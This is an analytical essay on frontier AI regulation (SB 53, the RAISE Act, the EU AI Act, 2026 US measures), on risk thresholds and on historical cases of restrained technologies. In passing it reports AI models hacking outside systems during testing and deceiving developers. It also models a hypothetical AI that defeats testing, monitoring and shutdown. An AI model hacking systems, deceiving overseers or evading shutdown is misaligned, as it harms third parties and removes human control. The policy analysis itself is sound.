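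New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition.

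The EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so the burden of proof is only partly on them.

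A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set limits in advance on the systemic risks they will accept, and not to proceed with a model that exceeds those limits. They choose the limits themselves, though the Commission can challenge them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

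For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue is $1.5 billion, while SB 53's $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue. If the company has an even chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine costs it $500,000 on average, so the fine alone would not stop it from skipping a safeguard that costs more than that. Bad publicity and lawsuits may do more to deter it.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the break-in probably counts only if the damage is catastrophic or the model deceived its developer in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. Several of the 2026 incidents might therefore fall outside the law.

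In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a broader definition of an incident, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biology. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a safety case concerned only with threats to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours, and a government agency could then require every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

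The near miss at Davis-Besse is a good argument for this approach because it could have warned the operators at Three Mile Island. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that are already public, so it would need to extend to internal testing, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

### The American measures of June and September 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers only models with advanced hacking ability. Officials were to develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also help officials choose those partners.

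All of this is voluntary, and the order includes no penalties. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. If testers found that a model could disable power grids, they could warn the developer but could not use the order to stop its release.

Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft in May because he thought it might weaken America's lead over China. That draft allowed 90 days for the review instead of 30 (IAPP, *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*). *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the voluntary approach but feared that the NSA director's wide discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Secret tests make this worry more serious,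 because a company has no good way to check whether officials treated it like its rivals. But publishing the tests in full would help developers train models to pass them.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

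1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensures that they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord applies throughout training and use, so it covers internal models that the June order could miss, but its duties are weak. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers as mandatory, but the accord states only that companies "should" adopt them. The accord sets no deadline, no standard for a satisfactory audit and no penalty. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

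*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer could help with this kind of failure, because the people who raise warnings would report to directors as well as executives. How much it helps depends on whether the directors are willing to delay a valuable product.

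Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

| Measure | Applies to | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Who can block a release |
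|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, mostly from companies with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | No official |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same companies | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | No official |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents | 3% of revenue or €15 million | European Commission |
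| Order of June 2026 | Models the NSA director considers advanced at hacking | Early access for the government, if the developer agrees | None | No official |
| Accord of September 2026 | Six signatory companies | Four layers of controls and audits | None | Only the company itself |

### Amodei's proposals for binding law

Eight days after the June order, Amodei proposed regulating frontier AI much as the FAA regulates airliners. Models above a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Companies would also have to secure their models against theft and promptly report incidents. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as going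 far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. Private testers could probably hire experts and update their methods faster than an agency. But if developers choose and pay them, a lenient tester will attract more business. Letting the government assign testers to developers would remove most of the incentive to be lenient.

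Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and would limit the blocking power to the four dangers. He seems to share some of Londoño's concern that officials could have too much discretion, but he wants them to have more power than the June order provides.

The comparison with aviation is weaker in two respects. The FAA has standards for wings, engines and software that engineers improved over decades in response to crashes, but AI testers have no comparable standards. The FAA's authority also begins earlier, because a manufacturer needs permission even for test flights. In Amodei's proposal, the government's power applies to a model's deployment, although models have already attacked other companies' systems during testing. He writes that stricter rules may become necessary if AI becomes more like nuclear material than aeroplanes.

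In November he went further and listed five elements that he thinks any effective federal law should include:

1. risk assessments
2. testing and auditing
3. independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing of frontier AI as a whole

The first two build on the June proposal, and the third would require something Anthropic has started doing voluntarily. The fourth has no equivalent in the rules for reactors or airliners, which limit how dangerous a product may be but not how quickly its successors may improve.

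Recursive self-improvement means AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Suppose the first generation of models takes six months to develop and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. All the generations, including the first, would fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months, however many there were. The fifth would take about six weeks, so safety tests that needed two months would no longer finish before the next model was ready. Shortages of chips and electricity would eventually slow development, but it could become too fast for testing well before that happened.

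A legal speed limit, like a voluntary one, would probably have to restrict computing power, in this case the share that a company gives to AI systems that do AI research. Test scores are an unreliable measure of progress because companies can train models to do well on particular tests. Companies might still evade the limit by relabeling the restricted research as something else, which is one reason to have evaluators on site.

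Amodei also wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and he thinks complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and both writers think liability alone is not enough.

### Could a number replace judgment?

None of these rules specifies how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks they should. He has suggested that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be no higher than about one in 100 million a year, and that developers should have to show their systems meet the limit. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build highly advanced AI ends with humans losing control of it. He named it after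 the limit Pearl Buck attributed to Compton.

Tegmark has put the constant above 90%, drawing on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They studied weaker AI models supervising stronger ones in four games and measured skill with Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated that supervision across a 400-point gap would succeed 52% of the time in a debate, 14% in a game of hidden identities, 10% in a search for deliberate flaws in code, and 9% in a wargame.

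These figures imply a 90% chance of losing control only if the gap will be that large, the games resemble real supervision, and a single failure is enough to lose control for good. The choice of game alone changes the success rate more than fivefold. The calculation is too uncertain to use for deciding whether a company may release a model, but it is still useful because it makes the assumptions explicit, and researchers can test some of them.

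Aviation regulators derived their one-in-a-billion target from an accident rate they already knew. No such rate exists for losing control of AI, and waiting to observe one would be dangerous and slow. Even 300 years without a catastrophe would show only that the risk was below about 1% a year, at 95% confidence. Confirming Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year with the same confidence would take 300 million years.

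The alternative is to calculate the risk from smaller failures, as nuclear engineers do. Say there is a 1 in 100 chance that training produces a model that would try to escape human control. Suppose also that testing, monitoring and emergency shutdown each fail to stop such a model 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000

But a model that can deceive its testers may also be able to deceive the monitors and prevent a shutdown. If half of these models could defeat all three safeguards, the chance would rise 500-fold, to about 1 in 200. Pumps in a nuclear plant can also fail from a shared cause, but a model might defeat its safeguards deliberately. Researchers have no agreed method for estimating how often a model would defeat all three, so a company could reach almost any answer by choosing favourable assumptions. Such assumptions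 can produce figures as extreme as Fouchier's estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years.

Russell's limit is so strict that the precision of the risk estimate hardly matters. The 2023 survey's median of 5%, spread over a century, is 1 in 2,000 a year, or 50,000 times his limit. Even someone who is 99.9% sure that there is no danger, and gives the survey's figure the remaining 0.1%, should estimate about 1 in 2 million a year, which is still 50 times too high. In practice, his limit would therefore act as a moratorium on any system that could plausibly cause extinction, until someone finds a much better way to prove that it is safe. Russell could reasonably accept that result, because he thinks developers should have to prove safety first. But lawmakers could place the burden of proof on developers without setting any number.

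Numbers are more useful for dangers that involve human misuse, because officials know something about the people who might cause them. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and that without safeguards each would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a mass-casualty attack. On average, there would be one attack per century. If society would tolerate only one every 10,000 years, the safeguards must stop 99% of these attempts. Nobody knows the true number of people, but if it were ten times smaller or larger, the safeguards would have to stop 90% or 99.9%. A company whose filters stop half of the attempts would fail to meet even the lowest of these requirements.

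Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended using numbers in roughly this way in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They thought risk estimates were too unreliable for companies to use directly in deciding whether a model could go ahead, but good enough to help them choose capability thresholds and safeguards.

### Too weak or too burdensome

Critics who want stronger rules object that companies still set most of their own limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is right about the danger of a commercial race, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when his company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable systems, and calls the standard that Anthropic wants other companies to copy "woefully inadequate".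 Karpf's objection applies well to the September accord, but less well to the June proposal, which would let the government block Anthropic's own products.

People who want lighter rules fear delays, compliance costs and political interference. When the White House announced the June order, it said that overseeing every new model would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". If a company released four models a year, a 90-day review before each release would indeed keep its newest model waiting almost permanently, unless testing began earlier in development.

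Compliance costs also burden small companies more. Audits costing $5 million a year would take 1% of $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.01% of $50 billion. This is one reason Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. California largely avoids the problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of SB 53. However, this lets a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing train a very powerful model and avoid most of the duties. A threshold based on computing power would cover that start-up and still exempt almost all small firms, since few can afford to train a model that large.

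Companies that operate nationally also complain about having to follow different laws in each state. So far this burden is small, because the two main state laws on frontier AI are very similar. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted the proposal by July. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft in June would have temporarily overridden certain state laws and set up a federal framework. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, the main American rules on catastrophic risks from frontier AI would be the June order and the September accord, which companies would be free to ignore.

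## Studies across many technologies: when risk slows, redirects or ends development

A single case history rarely shows what would have happened if nobody had known about the danger. Economists try to find out by comparing a technology that came to look riskier, or that a government restricted, with a similar one that was unaffected. In their studies, known risks sometimes slowed development for years and sometimes pushed it towards safer products. Other researchers have collected examples of technologies that people gave up, but the way they chose the examples makes them harder to learn from.

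### CT scanners after the 2009 overdoses

In October 2009, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles revealed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans, which combine X-ray images taken from many angles. Staff had set a scanner incorrectly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It found that the manufacturers had broken no rules, but newspapers covered the story for two years and doctors became more aware of the cancer risk.

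Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, measured how inventors responded. They compared eight patent categories concerned with radiation safety with the other categories for the same kinds of machine. Before 2010, a safety category averaged 1.29 fewer patents a year than the others. From 2010 to 2015 the other categories averaged 2.92, so if the gap had stayed the same, a safety category would have averaged

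2.92 − 1.29 = 1.63 patents a year

The actual average was 3.41, more than twice as high. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on the assumption that the gap would not have changed without the scandal, which is plausible here because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

In absolute terms the increase was small, at about 14 extra patents a year across the eight categories. Galasso and Luo estimate that at most 31% of it displaced other work on these machines, so most of it was additional research. Manufacturers also applied to sell about 30% more new radiation-emitting scanners and similar devices than the trend for other devices would predict. That result is less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. Nearly all of the increase in applications came from devices whose safety summaries mentioned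 dose.

Among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, high-radiation procedures meanwhile fell by about 20% relative to other kinds of imaging and had not recovered by 2017. Nobody knows how many of the forgone procedures would have helped a patient. Yet hospitals installed or upgraded CT scanners about 25% more often, relative to chest X-ray machines. Fear of radiation therefore reduced use of the technology and increased demand for safer versions of it.

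Some of the new safety features were simple, such as an alert when the settings would give too high a dose. Others changed how the scanner builds an image. The usual method was fast but needed a lot of radiation for a clear picture. An alternative, iterative reconstruction, starts with a guess and improves it step by step, which can cut the dose by as much as 80–90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s, when it took 45 minutes per image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. In 2014 it was still roughly ten times slower. Manufacturers invested heavily in it anyway after the scandal, and about half of the new CT systems offered it.

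Hospitals were willing to pay for safeguards, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to add them, unlike the developer in the worked example at the start. Pressure from the FDA also helped.

### When liability stops a product

The failure of a jaw implant had a very different result. Its maker, Vitek, went bankrupt in June 1990 after facing many lawsuits, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but that the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, so the company would have had to sell enough for 800 million implants to take in that much money.

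In a January 1993 letter that Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont told its customers that the costs of doing business with implant makers had become "unpredictable and excessive". DuPont and several other large companies stopped supplying material for permanent implants. In a survey at the time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

A simple model shows why charging more did not solve the problem. Suppose that the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1, that demand falls steadily as the price rises, and that the supplier has no production costs. If each unit also brings an expected legal cost of l, the supplier's most profitable price is (1 + l)/2 and its sales are (1 − l)/2. Raising l from 0 to 0.5 raises the price from 0.50 to 0.75 and halves sales. Once l reaches 1, no buyer will pay more than the legal cost, so the supplier leaves the market.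 A company like DuPont loses almost nothing by leaving, because it earns nearly all its money elsewhere.

After 1990, patents on implants fell by 36% relative to patents on other medical devices. Galasso and Luo left out jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits, so the figure covers devices such as heart valves and artificial hips. Patents fell further among American implant makers than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials, and not just a general fear of implants, caused much of the decline. Patents on the plastics themselves did not fall noticeably.

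In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. It never rose above its usual level to make up for the lost years, so the inventions were probably lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that estimate does not subtract the injuries some of those devices would have caused.

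In one respect, the 1998 law was better justified than the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability. Making DuPont liable did little for safety because the company had no control over the jaw implant's design, whereas a reactor's owner can do a great deal to prevent an accident.

Lawsuits against device makers have a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major case, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same type. Applications from competitors selling that type of product also fell, but by less. Applications recovered soon after the case ended, other product types were unaffected, and the firms did not file fewer patents. They seem to have kept inventing but waited to sell the results.

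One reason firms wait to redesign a product during a lawsuit is that the opposing lawyer may present the change as proof that the old version was defective. So although the threat of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to make their products safer, an actual lawsuit can delay the safer version. Still, the devices that firms introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, with a smaller share of their reported problems involving injury or death.

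These results fit an older finding about manufacturers in general. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers and found that liability costs raised research spending at low and moderate levels but reduced it at very high levels. At the sample's average level, liability raised research intensity (research spending relative to firm size) by 15%. A moderate threat of liability makes safety research worthwhile, but an extreme one can make the whole product unprofitable. This evidence is weaker than that of the later studies because it compares different firms at one time, so liability costs and research may rise together simply because inventive firms sell newer products that are more expensive to insure.

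### Limits on stem-cell research

Governments can also slow research by refusing to pay for it. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue, but only on cell lines that already existed. He was motivated by a moral objection to destroying embryos rather than a fear of accidents, so the policy offers evidence about the effects of limits but not about how scientists react to danger.

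In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tracked papers that cited 16 important articles on stem cells. They compared these with papers citing 51 articles on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but Bush's policy did not affect it. By comparing American and foreign authors in both fields, they estimated that American stem-cell research fell 35–40% below the level they would have expected without the policy.

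Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. The policy left private and state money unrestricted, and private funding soon roughly matched federal funding. But scientists who used both had to keep separate laboratories for the restricted work, which was easier at a rich university. Output recovered almost completely at the top 25 American universities but not elsewhere. The shortfall was also smaller among Americans who worked with foreign colleagues.

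The funding limit therefore had a more lasting effect on who did the research than on how much was done. The study could not count scientists who left for unrelated subjects, since their papers would no longer cite the 16 articles. The result also depends on how attractive the field is to other funders. Donors and companies funded stem cell research because it might lead to treatments for common diseases. Few would fund experiments that make bird flu more contagious, so a funding pause like the one in 2014 is harder to get around.

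### Collections of technologies that people gave up

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* looks for technologies that people abandoned altogether, which none of the studies above covers. A technology qualifies if it offered someone a large gain but concern about ethics or harm to others outweighed that gain. By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases: nuclear power in some countries, geoengineering and human challenge trials. It listed about a dozen more that it considered plausible but had not studied, including genetically modified crops and airships.

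In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from the three investigations by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. He thinks social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them, and a few prestigious scientists can greatly influence a field while it is young. He also points out that limits on use slow development, because engineers learn to make things cheaper and safer by building them. He blames regulation for most of the rise in American reactor costs, which is more than the evidence on nuclear construction supports.

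His biggest doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to build these technologies. A technology may be worth trillions of dollars to the world but very little to the company that could build it, so the company may choose not to build it even if it doesn't fear the risk.

This doubt is weaker for geoengineering, which here means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Just 2% of the lowest benefit would be $20 billion, twice the highest cost, so on these figures a large country would profit by acting alone. But most of the benefit is decades away, and the particles would start to work within months or years, so there is little reason to spray them yet.

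Scientists have done surprisingly few experiments on solar geoengineering. For decades climate scientists avoided the subject, until Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, but opponents still objected to outdoor experiments. In 2011 British researchers planned to test a hose attached to a balloon by spraying water. More than 50 campaign groups eventually signed a letter against the test. The team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of the protest and partly because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on similar equipment, which the lead scientist cited as a conflict of interest. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and several environmental groups objected,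 and Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later. The university ended the project in 2024.

Experiments are one way to find out whether geoengineering is safe, but opponents object to them on the grounds that nobody has shown that it is. Critics of a ban on mirror life can similarly argue that it would block research needed to assess the risk, but a living mirror cell is far riskier than a small geoengineering test with a balloon.

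The restraint may also be temporary. In 2025 ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, but nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several. Korzekwa thinks earlier trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts estimates that this could have saved 100,000 to a million lives.

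That estimate may be too high. Factories could not make enough vaccine in early 2021, so earlier approval would have helped less unless production had also started earlier. Trials in healthy young volunteers also provide little evidence of how well a vaccine protects old people. Still, the potential benefit was large compared with the risk. If 200 volunteers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 0.02. Even a 1 in 100 chance of saving 10,000 lives would save 100 lives on average.

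Review boards must approve such trials, and Korzekwa argues that they have the wrong incentives. People will blame a board if a volunteer dies, but not if patients die because a vaccine came late. A board can therefore be too cautious because other people receive the benefit, whereas the developer in the worked example is not cautious enough. But Congress had good reason to require the boards in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

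### Protest, cost and low military value

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives a longer and more varied list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, a Soviet version of the internet, and English sawmills that nobody built for centuries because investors wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas acknowledges that the reasons for restraint are hard to separate. Many projects ended because they looked too expensive, duplicated something else or lost a bureaucratic fight. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few.

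Some of the most frightening weapons on his list were not very useful. Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, about 670 times the size of Castle Bravo. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as the two-thirds power. One such bomb would therefore devastate about 460 times the area of a one-megaton bomb, whereas 10,000 one-megaton bombs would devastate 10,000 times that area. The United States never built Teller's bomb, but because smaller bombs could destroy more, this is weak evidence that it would give up a weapon it needed.

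Weather weapons are a better example of public pressure, though Maas credits treaties with ending them. From 1967, American aircraft seeded clouds over South-East Asia to flood enemy supply routes. The flights stopped in July 1972, two days after a newspaper exposed them. The treaty against using the weather as a weapon came in 1977, so it cannot have ended the flights, but it may have kept the practice from returning. The flights were also easy to give up, because nobody had shown that the extra rain did much good.

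Several causes usually combine to slow, redirect or end a technology's development. Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s and formally gave up the idea in 1968. Campaigners had helped turn the public against the bomb, and the issue threatened to split the governing party. But the government also wanted the money for its welfare state, and doubted that a small arsenal would deter an attack. Protest probably made the decision easier, but no one can say whether Sweden would have built the bomb without the protests.

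Protesters had a clearer effect on genetically modified crops in Europe, even though companies had a profitable product and no accident had occurred. Public opinion turned against the crops in the late 1990s, and in 1999 European governments stopped approving new ones for several years. Farmers in the European Union now grow about 0.1 million hectares of them, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The protests nearly ended the technology in Europe but did not stop it from spreading elsewhere. A regional halt may be enough for people who object to a crop in their own fields, but it would give little protection against a danger that crosses borders.

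### The selection problem

The technologies that become famous are mostly those that somebody built, such as the atomic bomb, and people who say that nobody can stop a technology usually have these examples in mind. Maas points out that a weapon that was planned but never built gets only a brief mention in histories, and historians may assume that it would not have worked anyway.

Suppose people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 70 and gave up 30 because of the risk. If everyone remembers the 70 but only 5 of the 30, restraint will seem to have happened in 5 of 75 cases, or about 7%, when the true figure is 30%.

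A list of restrained technologies includes only cases of restraint, so adding more entries cannot show how common restraint is. The list can show that restraint is possible and suggest what causes it, but to test a suggested cause, researchers need to compare these technologies with ones that went ahead. Even if protests preceded most of the abandoned projects, for example, they may have preceded just as many that went ahead.

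Researchers could avoid both problems by starting with a complete list of proposals from one date, such as every weapon that a defence ministry considered in 1960, and finding out what happened to each. The closest thing in Maas's survey is a count of national nuclear weapons programmes, which reports that governments started or considered between 31 and 38 and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so about three-quarters of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. This is much more restraint than the history of the first bomb suggests. But the count includes some plans that never got far, and many countries gave up because an ally promised to protect them with its own nuclear weapons. It also measures how many countries chose to have the weapon, not whether anyone would invent it.

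A technology can also be listed as restrained because nobody can build it yet, as with mirror life, or because its opponents have won so far. It may be too early to count such a technology as stopped.

### Leaded petrol: a pause that led to the wrong requirement

A count of which technologies went ahead also does not show whether their safety requirements worked. Leaded petrol went ahead after a pause and an official inquiry, but its safety rules did not prevent most of the harm.

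In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and others died at two more plants. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. In May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, called a conference.

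Some experts there foresaw the wider danger. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, thought a factory might control its lead but nobody could control lead in the streets.

The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to study leaded petrol. It examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban as long as suitable rules governed the fuel's distribution and use. It also warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for further research. Sales resumed that year. The new rules protected workers who handled the concentrated liquid and limited it to 3 cubic centimetres per gallon of petrol.

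These rules addressed the acute poisoning that had caused the pause. Factories became much safer, but the limit still allowed about 3 grams of lead per gallon, and most of that lead came out of the exhaust. Because the limit applied per gallon, Americans could release ten times as much lead when they burned ten times as much petrol. The committee had studied adult men for a few months, whereas the worst harm turned out to be damage to children's brains over years. The industry paid for most of the research on the subject for the next four decades.

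Between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol declined, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%. The United States banned the fuel for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans then living by an average of about 2.6 points.

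The 1926 rules also gave nobody a reason to look for a substitute for lead. Engineers already knew that adding alcohol to petrol prevented knocking, but this took far more alcohol than lead, and General Motors could not patent it. American companies started to move away from lead in the 1970s partly because regulators had set limits on other exhaust gases. Carmakers met those limits with catalytic converters, which leaded petrol would have ruined.
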